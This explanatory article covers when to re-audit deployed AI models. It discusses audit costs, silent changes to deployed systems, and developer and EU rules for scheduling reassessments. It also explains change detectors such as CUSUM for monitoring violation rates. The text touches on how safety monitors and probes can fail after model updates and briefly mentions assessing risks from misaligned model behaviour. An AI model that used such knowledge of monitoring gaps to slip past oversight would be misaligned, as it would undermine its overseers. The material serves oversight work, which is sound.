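# When to Re-Audit a Deployed AI Model: Change Detection and Limited Query Budgets

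## What is a safety audit of a deployed model, and what can change after it?

A safety audit of an AI model is a full, costly assessment of the harm the model could do and of the safeguards meant to prevent it. Auditors test for dangerous capabilities, such as writing working attack code, and ask experts to try to coax the model into forbidden behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. Once the model is in service, its developer keeps adjusting it and its users keep finding new things to ask of it, so after a while the audit no longer describes the system in use. Deciding when to pay for the next audit therefore depends on detecting changes. Statistics has a long literature on spotting them in a stream of data, and machine-learning research on concept drift covers the case where someone must pay for each true answer.

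Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a limited audit of one system costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and takes several weeks to a few months of work. A deeper audit, which also checks that the audited model is the one in service, might cost $1 million or more. They describe these estimates as loose and very uncertain. They use the word "audit" only for assessments by outside parties with access to non-public information, but it can also cover developers' assessments of their own models, because these work in much the same way and raise the same question of timing.

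### What the result describes

Any audit needs some way to decide whether an output is bad. The trusted but expensive source of that decision is the oracle: an expert reviewer, say, or a strong judge model (a language model that scores the outputs of another model). The oracle's verdict on one output, such as "violation" or "no violation", is a label. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes a formula from the testing of safety-critical software that shows how labels turn into a failure rate. Let P(x) be the share of requests that take the form x, f(x) the response of the service, and O(x, f(x)) the label, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

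failure rate = Σ P(x) · O(x, f(x)), summed over all requests x.

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so in practice O is an average over several responses. Zhao offers the formula for reliability and treats safety separately, because safety also needs an analysis of hazards and attackers. A violation rate still has this form. It depends on the requests people send (P), the service that answers them (f) and the oracle that judges the answers (O), and an audit measures it for one combination of the three.

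Much of an audit does not estimate a rate. Red-teamers search for failures, and finding many of them is only weak evidence of how often users run into them. Zhao illustrates this with an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that surfaced, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults removes 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that surfaces every five years removes 0.2. The rare faults hardly matter for ordinary reliability, but an attacker who looks for a 5,000-year fault may find it in an afternoon. A steady violation rate in everyday traffic is therefore weak evidence about what a determined person could extract, and an audit has to examine both.

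Auditors can honestly sign only narrow conclusions. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a limited audit: three weeks of testing through the API (the interface that lets other software send requests to a model) turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion is limited to a particular testing period, kind of access and system, and does not cover next month's version. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each one to state the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

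### What can change in the service

After an audit, a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can change through further training or through quantisation, which stores them at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. Other parts of the deployed system can change too. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), the classifiers that filter inputs and outputs, the sources a model can search, its tools, the routing of requests between models, and the amount of computing allowed for each answer. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds retained memory and workflows, and recommends evaluating the whole configuration to be deployed, because these parts can alter behaviour even when the weights don't change.

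A well-documented case comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints about its coding assistant to three changes, none of which touched the API:

| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Days in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
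| Caching bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| System-prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The harm here was worse code, not a safety violation, and the days are counted from change to repair, which is longer than the time to first suspicion. The case matters for audits because the usual checks did poorly. Human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the caching bug. Several weeks of internal testing also missed the effect of the system-prompt line. Anthropic found it only after running a broader set of evaluations and removing lines one at a time, when one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation in user feedback.

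Some changes to a deployed model are more concerning than others. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and flag unsafe requests. The researchers trained probes on the original model, froze them, and then altered the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, quantisation changed the average score by less than half a point on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests lowered it much more. These scores measure the probes' performance rather than the model's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence that quantisation has a mild effect. Operators also often update a model without updating its monitor, a problem that this experiment exposes and that *Do Activation Monitors Survive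 Model Updates?* (2026) examines.

Outsiders have an even harder time, because a model's name doesn't reliably identify the system that answers a request. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while moving it through ten releases. Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenAI's own API serve the same underlying model, but Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's API does not. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers and found that seven published quantitative safety results, but none of the nine let an outside party confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation.

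### Changes in the users and in the judge

The requests a service receives can change even when the service doesn't. New customers bring other languages and problems, and attackers share new ways to get past the safeguards. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If four in five requests resemble the easier set, overall accuracy is about 84%. If four in five resemble the harder set, the same model's accuracy is about 62%.

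The judge can also change. A developer may rewrite the rubric, recruit different reviewers or upgrade the judge model, and a stricter judge will report more violations even if the service hasn't changed. Zhao therefore asks for separate version records of the service and of its measurement.

Drift researchers have names for some of these changes. Write x for an input and y for the correct answer. Covariate shift, which many papers call virtual drift, is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while P(y|x), the relation between input and correct answer, stays fixed. Concept drift in the strict sense is a change in P(y|x). *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) makes this distinction. Suppose a clinic adopts a chatbot that mostly helps with homework, and medical questions flood in. This is covariate shift, because the correct answer to each question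 has not changed, but the chatbot now faces questions it may handle badly. If a health authority then revises the safe dose of a common drug, that is concept drift, because the same question now has a different correct answer and the old answer is dangerous.

Writers use the term "concept drift" loosely, though. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) applies it to any unforeseeable change in the process that generates the data. The strict distinction is worth keeping because the kind of change affects whether detecting it takes labels. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) notes that people typically find a shift in inputs by looking at the inputs alone, whereas finding a change in the relation between inputs and answers typically takes labels.

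Neither term quite fits the most common change to a deployed model, which is an update by its developer. Both terms describe a fixed model in a changing world, whereas an update changes the model and may leave the questions and correct answers the same. Behavioural drift is a better name. It means a change over time in how often the deployed model produces a given kind of output, whatever the cause. If y stands for the oracle's label on the model's output instead of the correct answer, an update looks exactly like concept drift, so the same detectors can be used. It also means that an alarm from them does not identify the cause.

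For planned updates, *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, suggests sending the same requests to the old and new versions and recording the share for which the type of outcome differs, such as when one version answers and the other refuses. A difference may be an improvement, so the check only identifies requests to inspect. It also misses cases where both versions answer but the new answer is worse.

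### The scheduling problem

An operator could audit on a fixed schedule. At $450,000 each, the middle of the range for a limited audit, four audits a year cost $1.8 million, and if a harmful change happens at a random time, the next audit begins about six weeks later on average. Monthly audits cut that delay to about two weeks but cost $5.4 million a year, and they would overlap because each takes several weeks. The alternative is to monitor the service at low cost between audits and run an audit when something seems to have changed. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list how often to monitor among the field's open questions.

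Watching for changes involves a trade-off between detecting them quickly and avoiding false alarms. Detection delay is the time, or the number of items, between a change and the alarm it causes. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines average run length as the expected number of observations to an alarm when there is no change, so a longer run length means fewer false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show the trade-off in one simulated run, where the average of a noisy signal rises slightly at item 500. With the alarm threshold at 2, their detector catches the rise 60 items later. With the threshold at 1, it would react to the rise sooner, but it gives a false alarm at item 112.

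An illustrative service makes the trade concrete. It handles 10,000 conversations a day, and its experts can label 100 of them, so its query budget, the share of outputs for which it may buy a label, is b = 1%. At first 1% of conversations contain a violation. Then something changes and the rate doubles to 2%. Users now meet 200 violations a day instead of 100, but if the experts label a random sample, the number they can expect to find rises only from one a day to two. Suppose the operator raises an alarm whenever a single day's labels contain some minimum number of violations:

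| Violations in one day's labels that trigger an alarm | Average days between false alarms at a 1% rate | Average days to an alarm after the rate doubles | Extra violations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 4 | 1.7 | 170 |
| 3 or more | 13 | 3 | 310 |
| 4 or more | 54 | 7 | 710 |
| 5 or more | 291 | 20 | 2,000 |

This rule is crude because it uses only today's data, and better detectors exist. But it shows how the price of an audit determines how strict the alarm should be. If every alarm triggers a $450,000 audit, a threshold of four violations wastes about $3 million a year on false alarms, more than the total cost of quarterly audits. A threshold of five wastes about $560,000 a year and allows some 2,000 extra violations before anyone reacts.

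As drift research assumes, the operator in this example buys labels one at a time, at a roughly constant price, and each label answers the same yes-or-no question. Even these labels are hard to get in practice. One of the barriers that Rao and colleagues collected is that true labels after deployment are often late, costly or unavailable. This pushes operators towards proxies, which are cheap signals such as a small judge model's score, the refusal rate or the probabilities a model assigns to its words.

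An audit is done as a batch with a large fixed cost, so it can't be bought in small daily portions. It also measures many outcomes, such as those on cyberattacks, biological weapons and resistance to manipulation, and any of them can worsen while the others hold steady. Watching each outcome separately multiplies the false alarms. Twenty independent streams that each give a false alarm every 291 days on average will together give one roughly every two weeks. Audits also test some things that never appear in a random sample of conversations. For example, auditors may examine a version of the model with its safeguards removed to learn the worst it could do if those safeguards failed, which labelling ordinary traffic can't show.

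## How do developers and regulators decide when to audit again?

The rules now in force schedule audits in three ways. Some require an audit after a fixed number of months. Some require one after an event such as a new release or a serious incident. Others have the developer run a smaller test often and use the result to decide whether to do a full audit. Most developers and regulators combine at least two of these methods.

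The main European rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but the code offers a way to meet the obligations that the EU's AI Act places on providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that these obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published their own policies by December 2025. The European code calls the resource-intensive step a "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", Google calls it a "critical capability assessment", and OpenAI calls it a "deep dive".

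### Clocks

Anthropic's reporting interval can be shorter than the European one. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally, as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication.

Under Measure 7.6 of the European code, a company must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an updated Model Report at least every six months for each of its most capable models. The update must be based on a full risk assessment, though the company need not repeat earlier work that still holds. OpenAI may read this duty more loosely. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it has committed to reassess every six months whether its reports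 need updating, which would not always require an update.

The code lets a company skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (the tools and access it has) have not changed since the last one. The company can also skip the update if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the company has identified, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

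The exception for unchanged models weakens the fixed schedule. The schedule is useful mainly because it catches changes that nobody noticed, but a company that hasn't noticed a change may conclude that there was none and skip the update. The exception also depends only on whether the model has changed, so the company has to catch a change in users under a separate provision on material changes in use.

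Annual reviews mostly cover a company's procedures. Companies that sign the European code must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a similar promise. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. For a service updated as often as DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", an annual audit would examine about one release in six.

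### Events

When a company releases a model under the European code, its Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would stop holding. If one of them comes about, a new assessment is due. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse in much the same way. Measure 7.6 also gives other grounds:

- a material change in what the model can do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing per answer
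- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one
- new findings that cast doubt on the earlier tests

An audit can expire even if nobody has changed the model. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an updated assessment, it must finish that assessment before releasing the change.

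Other changes must first be discovered, and Measure 3.5 requires companies to look for them after release. The code's examples of suitable methods include collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who report flaws, watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The measure sets no minimum for how often a company must look or how many conversations it must examine.

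A company has to judge whether a change is "material" before it runs the assessment that would settle the question, and that judgement can be wrong. In spring 2026, a new line in the system prompt and a caching bug caused problems with Anthropic's coding assistant, yet neither would have looked like grounds for a new safety assessment. A change that weakened a model's refusals could go unassessed for the same reason.

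Anthropic's triggers used to leave less to judgement. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment once six months had passed or "effective compute" had grown more than fourfold since the last one, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both counts as a fourfold rise. Anthropic's public notes on versions 2.1 and 2.2 mention no change to these triggers, and version 3.0 replaced the whole policy in February 2026.

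Anthropic publishes an extra analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks, either from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or from automating AI research.

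A company can check its own records to see whether compute has risen fourfold, but whether a model is "significantly more capable" is a matter of opinion. However, compute has become a worse guide to capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often, and sometimes without a major training run. Such improvements may never set off a trigger based on training compute.

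Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the events that trigger an evaluation. They include every planned release of a frontier model, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Small updates also count if they bring "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. OpenAI can only learn of such an increase by testing the update, so in practice this trigger requires some quick test of every update.

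OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also argues for starting earlier. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent reasoning models. OpenAI is still writing the framework for this.

### Cheap tests that gate expensive ones

Google describes its gate in the most detail. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by helping people with modest resources to build biological weapons. It also introduces lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google carries out a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions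 it works in steps:

1. When a round of post-training ends (the later training that shapes how a model behaves), Google makes a "material capability change assessment". It compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, using such things as the model's origin, its size and its scores on general benchmarks.
2. Google may then run light-weight versions of its "early warning evaluations", including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model remains below the critical and tracked levels.
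3. If the model has materially improved, and Google believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for calling the risks acceptable, it carries out a new critical capability assessment. This centres on the full early warning evaluations, which test specific threats and give the model extra tools and computing, as a capable attacker would.

Google also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to flag models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two must be larger when progress is faster. If scores on some test rose by 5 points a month and assessments were six months apart, the threshold would have to be at least 30 points below the critical level. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or adjust the threshold.

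When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, usually with added safeguards. If Google judges that the model is still far from that level, it may update the threshold instead. This is a sensible way to deal with a false alarm, but because Google can move the threshold after a model has crossed it, the alarm has no fixed error rate.

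Google's steps are designed to detect new capabilities. An update that made a model refuse fewer dangerous requests, or a change to its system prompt or a filter, might leave its benchmark scores unchanged, and the first step would then give Google no reason to continue. Google handles safeguards separately and may revise its estimate of the remaining risk based on findings from post-release monitoring. It would have to detect behavioural drift through that monitoring.

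Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests called "Scalable Evaluations" on every covered model. These tests use proxies to estimate whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign of a possible crossing. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a second stage, a deep dive, which may include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies or evaluations by outside organisations. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may decide that no further action is needed.

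In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with European and Californian law. The framework states that some of its less intensive tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary deep dive. A miss is more serious, because a dangerous model that scores below the indicative thresholds may not be evaluated further before release. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate the less intensive tests, but the framework sets no interval for them.

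OpenAI's Astra model went through both stages in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. On 1 September, it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further evaluations had led it to designate Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Confirming the concern took 25 days. Few people were exposed during that time because Astra was not yet on the market, but the public would have been using a deployed model throughout. Because experts were involved from the start, the case gives little idea of how well the automated tests work alone.

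OpenAI was revising the framework within weeks of the first Astra announcement, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Under Measure 1.2 of the European code, companies also run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the code's standards for full evaluations. A company can define the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, computing per answer or the tools a model can use, and must justify its choice in its framework. It then uses the results, its monitoring and any serious incidents to decide whether to broaden the assessment or run a full one. The measure does not specify a score that would require either step.

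### What audits cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate prices, and the developers' documents add some figures for time. Astra's second round of evaluations took 25 days. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days, which covers a review of the report's evidence and reasoning but no new round of tests.

Constant monitoring can also be expensive. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%. If that overhead applied to a service's whole computing bill, then at any bill above $9 million a year, monitoring would cost more than four limited audits at $450,000 each. Even signals that cost little to check in one conversation can be expensive to check across a large service. Checking only a sample of conversations would cost less.

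Regulators need people to read audit results. The European code's drafters supported a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200.

An audit is easier to start when the auditors are already on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, as pilot assessors who will work in a secure environment on the company's premises. Assessors with standing access could respond to an alarm without first negotiating terms, though the pilot is too new to show whether they will.

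### Why developers keep room for judgement

Developers defend loose audit schedules partly by arguing that more time improves the work. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra time had let its teams get better at drawing out the model's abilities, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A three-day delay is weak support for adding three months. The same review included a better reason for the extension, since some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests without these techniques can underestimate a model's abilities, and an audit that does so is of little use even if it is on time.

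Developers also argue that they can't know in advance which tests will matter. Anthropic makes this point about its capability thresholds in its current policy, and Google expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. The problem seems to be getting worse. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. If a strict rule required a test that was no longer useful for the newest models, developers would have to keep running it anyway.

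These arguments justify flexibility about what an audit tests more than about when it happens. A company can promise to reassess a model by 1 March without promising which tests it will use. The company that decides whether a change is material also pays for the audit, and may have to delay a release while the audit runs. Outsiders have little say in whether a change counts as material. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a Risk Report in only two cases. One is when the public version omits important information and the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for a review. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

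### Delays and error rates

None of these timing rules limits how long a harmful change may go unnoticed. Where they set deadlines for dealing with a problem, the time runs from the moment the company learns of it or reaches a conclusion about it:

| Source | What the company must produce | Deadline | Time runs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | First report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
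| European Commission | First report on a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| European Commission | First report on a death | 10 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| European Commission | First report on serious harm to health or property | 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| European Commission | Updated Model Report after a change the company did not plan | "A reasonable amount of time" | Awareness of the grounds for an update |
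| Anthropic | Analysis of an internal model with significantly greater risks | 30 days | Anthropic's own determination |

These deadlines start only when a company notices a change, so only the regular assessment schedule limits how long an unnoticed change goes unassessed. If assessments are six months apart, the next one comes on average three months after a harmful change. In the illustrative service whose violation rate doubles, that delay leads to about 9,000 extra violations, compared with about 2,000 with daily labelling and an alarm at five violations.

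Public reporting can take even longer. If a change happens just after the coverage date of one Anthropic Risk Report, that report may take up to 30 days to appear and the next one another six months, so the change may go unreported for almost seven months. Anthropic may well notice the change sooner, but its policy does not specify how soon it should.

The timing rules don't set a false-alarm rate either, or a minimum share of dangerous models that the lighter tests must catch. OpenAI comes closest. It aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning that few alarms are false and few real crossings are missed, but it sets no number for either. Under the European code, companies must build a safety margin into their decisions to allow for weak testing and later improvements in capability, but they choose its size.

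Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to give warning before further scaling made a model dangerous. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

A developer would struggle to measure what share of dangerous models a cheap test misses, because it would need many models known to be dangerous, and Astra was the first that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. False alarms are easier to count. OpenAI could publish how many deep dives it has started because of a high score on a cheap test, and how many of them found that the model had not crossed the threshold.

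## How do CUSUM and window-based detectors notice a change?

A statistical detector monitors a stream of measurements, here the labels that an oracle gives to a random sample of outputs. Unlike the rules for timing audits, it lets an operator choose an acceptable rate of false alarms and then estimate how long a real change will go unnoticed.

The daily rule in the illustrative service, which raises an alarm when one day's labels contain too many violations, is a simple detector of this kind, called a Shewhart chart. It ignores earlier days, so if the alarm needs four violations in one day, three a day for a week would never set it off, even though they would be strong evidence that the rate had risen from 1%. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up the evidence across days.

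### Building the cumulative sum

Let f₀ be the distribution of labels before a change and f₁ the distribution after it. The evidence in one label x is its log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = log [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ]

The log-likelihood ratio for a label is positive if the label is more likely after the change and negative if it is less likely. In the illustrative service, the violation rate doubles from 1% to 2%. A violation is twice as likely after the change, so it adds log(0.02/0.01) = 0.693 (all logarithms here are natural). A clean output is slightly less likely, at 98% instead of 99%, so it subtracts about 0.0102.

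Sₙ is the total evidence from the first n labels. While the rate stays at 1%, a hundred labels contain on average one violation and 99 clean outputs, and the total falls by about 0.31. If the rate changes to 2%, a hundred labels contain on average two violations and 98 clean outputs, and the total starts to rise, by about 0.39 per hundred labels.

A fixed alarm level for Sₙ itself would work badly. After 100 quiet days at 100 labels a day, the total would stand near −31, and it would take about 8,000 labels at the new rate just to get back to zero. CUSUM therefore measures how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far:

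Wₙ = Sₙ − min(S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ)

It raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. The operator doesn't have to store the history, because the same number comes from a one-line update:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), starting from W₀ = 0

Whenever the total reaches a new low, W is zero, and the count of evidence restarts from there. Xie and colleagues explain the update another way. The operator doesn't know when the change happened, so the update gives the largest sum of evidence over all possible starting points.

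In the illustrative service, one violation raises W from zero to 0.69, and it takes 68 clean outputs in a row to bring it back down. With a threshold of 9.2, an alarm requires at least 14 violations, and 14 are enough only if fewer than 50 clean outputs fall among them. Violations that are more spread out can still trigger an alarm, but it takes more of them.

### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides established

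The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954 as a way to inspect a continuing process. He also defined the average run length and used it to analyse the procedure. He had arrived at CUSUM by intuition and had no proof that it was the best way to use the data.

Gary Lorden supplied a first proof in 1971. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, credits him with the first minimax theory of change detection, which judges each detector by its worst case. The theory compares detectors that must achieve the same average run length. A detector's worst-case delay is its average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the least helpful sequence of earlier labels. For CUSUM, that is a sequence that leaves W at zero. Lorden showed that as the required run length grows, the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest possible one approaches 1.

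That left open whether another detector might do better at the run lengths people use in practice. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for any average run length above one label, as *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) recounts. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes the quantity he minimised as the longest the average delay can be, whatever the earlier observations were.

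The theorem applies only when the labels are independent, the change is sudden and lasting, and the operator knows both f₀ and f₁. The worst-case criterion is also pessimistic. In 1985, Moshe Pollak proposed a milder one that averages over the labels before the change instead of assuming the worst case. CUSUM performs well under this criterion when false alarms are rare, but the 2011 survey still listed finding the exactly optimal detector as an open problem.

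### How long an alarm takes

When false alarms are rare, the average delay of CUSUM is roughly

delay ≈ log(average run length) / D(f₁‖f₀)

D(f₁‖f₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. It is the average of ℓ(x) after the change, which is how much evidence for the change a typical new label carries. If the two distributions are the same, it is zero and no number of labels will help. W gains D per label on average, so the formula divides the height W has to climb to reach its threshold by D.

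The distance is a logarithm because ℓ is a logarithm. When the evidence equals b, the labels are e^b times more likely under the new rate than under the old. If nothing has changed, evidence counted from a given label has at most a 1 in e^b chance of ever reaching b. This guarantee, which also makes it possible to check a monitor constantly, means that a threshold of log(10,000) = 9.21 gives an average run length of at least 10,000 labels. To double the run length, the operator raises the threshold by only 0.693. According to Xie and colleagues, Tze Leung Lai later proved that no detector can do noticeably better than the formula when false alarms are very rare, even under Pollak's milder criterion.

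In the illustrative service after the change, every fifty labels contain on average one violation, which adds 0.693 to the sum, and 49 clean outputs, which together subtract about 0.497. The net increase is 0.196, or about 0.0039 per label. At that rate, the sum takes about 2,350 labels to reach 9.21, or 24 days at 100 labels a day. Doubling the run length to 20,000 would add only about 180 labels.

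The same calculation for other rates that double, with the same run length, gives:

| Violation rate | A clean output subtracts | Average evidence per label after the change | Delay in labels | Days at 100 labels a day | Violations found by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.0541 | 0.0207 | 450 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.0102 | 0.0039 | 2,350 | 24 | 47 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 23,800 | 238 | 48 |

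The last column shows why rare harms are slow to detect. Each violation adds 0.693 in every row, and the alarm comes after a little under fifty violations, which take longer to find when violations are rarer. Clean outputs add little evidence of a change, because each one is almost as likely after the change as before it. A larger change takes far fewer labels to detect. If the rate jumped from 1% to 5% and the operator had set CUSUM for that jump, the formula gives a delay of about 220 labels.

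These delays are longer than necessary, especially for rare violations, because the guarantee used to set the threshold treats every label as a separate chance of a false alarm. In the 1% stream, W changes so little with each label that the chances at neighbouring labels overlap almost completely. A closer calculation that treats violations as random arrivals gives an average run length of about 4 million labels at a threshold of 9.21, which is over a century at 100 labels a day. A threshold of about 3.3 is enough for an average run length of 10,000 labels, and it cuts the delay to about 670 labels, or roughly a week. For the rise from 5% to 10%, the delay falls from 450 labels to about 200.

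Calibrated this way, CUSUM has the same false-alarm rate as the rule that needs five violations in one day, but it detects the doubling in about nine days instead of 20. Users therefore encounter about 930 extra violations instead of 2,000. An operator who can simulate the stream should set the threshold by simulation and use the formula only for rough planning.

Getting the two rates wrong can do more damage than a poor threshold. With f₀ at 1% and f₁ at 2%, W tends to rise only when the true rate is above about 1.44%, so a lasting rise to 1.4% would set off an alarm only by chance. It is just as easy to set f₀ too low. If an audit finds 20 violations in 2,000 random outputs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 1.5%. At 1.5%, W would tend to rise even though nothing had changed since the audit.

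### Slow and recurring changes

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) sorts changes by how the new state replaces the old one. A sudden change happens at one moment, such as when a new system prompt goes to everyone at once. In a gradual change, the two states coexist while the new one takes over, as when a developer moves first a tenth and then half of the traffic to a new model version. An incremental change passes through intermediate states, as might happen if attackers improved a technique a little every week. In a recurrent change, an earlier state comes back, as when homework questions return at the start of each school term.

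CUSUM's optimality covers only sudden, lasting changes. Suppose the violation rate climbs evenly from 1% to 2% over 100 days. For the first 44 days it is below 1.44%, and W still tends to fall. A recurring problem can go undetected. If the rate doubles every weekend and returns to normal on Monday, each weekend adds about 0.8 to W on average, and the next five weekdays can subtract about 1.6. W therefore tends to lose the weekend's gain before the next weekend, even though users encounter 200 extra violations every week. An operator who suspects such a pattern could run a separate CUSUM on weekend labels.

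### Detectors that estimate the baseline

The Page–Hinkley test is related to CUSUM but doesn't need known rates. It compares each observation with the average of the stream so far. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang et al., 2025) describes the test as subtracting a permitted amount from each difference, adding the results to a running total, and raising an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In the usual version, the alarm depends on how far the total has risen above its minimum, as in CUSUM.

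If a violation counts as 1 and a clean output as 0, the average is 1%, and the permitted amount is half a percentage point, then each violation adds 0.985 to the sum and each clean output subtracts 0.015. About 66 clean outputs therefore cancel one violation, which is close to the 68 in CUSUM for a doubling. Page–Hinkley is thus well suited to a sudden, lasting rise. A slow rise is harder to detect because the new labels also enter the average and raise the baseline. When short surges recur, the clean outputs between them cancel what each surge added, as in CUSUM.

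The Drift Detection Method (DDM), introduced in 2004, tracks the error rate p since the last reset and its standard error s, and records the lowest value of p + s. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes its two alarm levels. At the warning level, the system starts saving data for a possible update, and at the drift level, it replaces the model. By convention, the levels are two and three standard errors above the recorded minimum.

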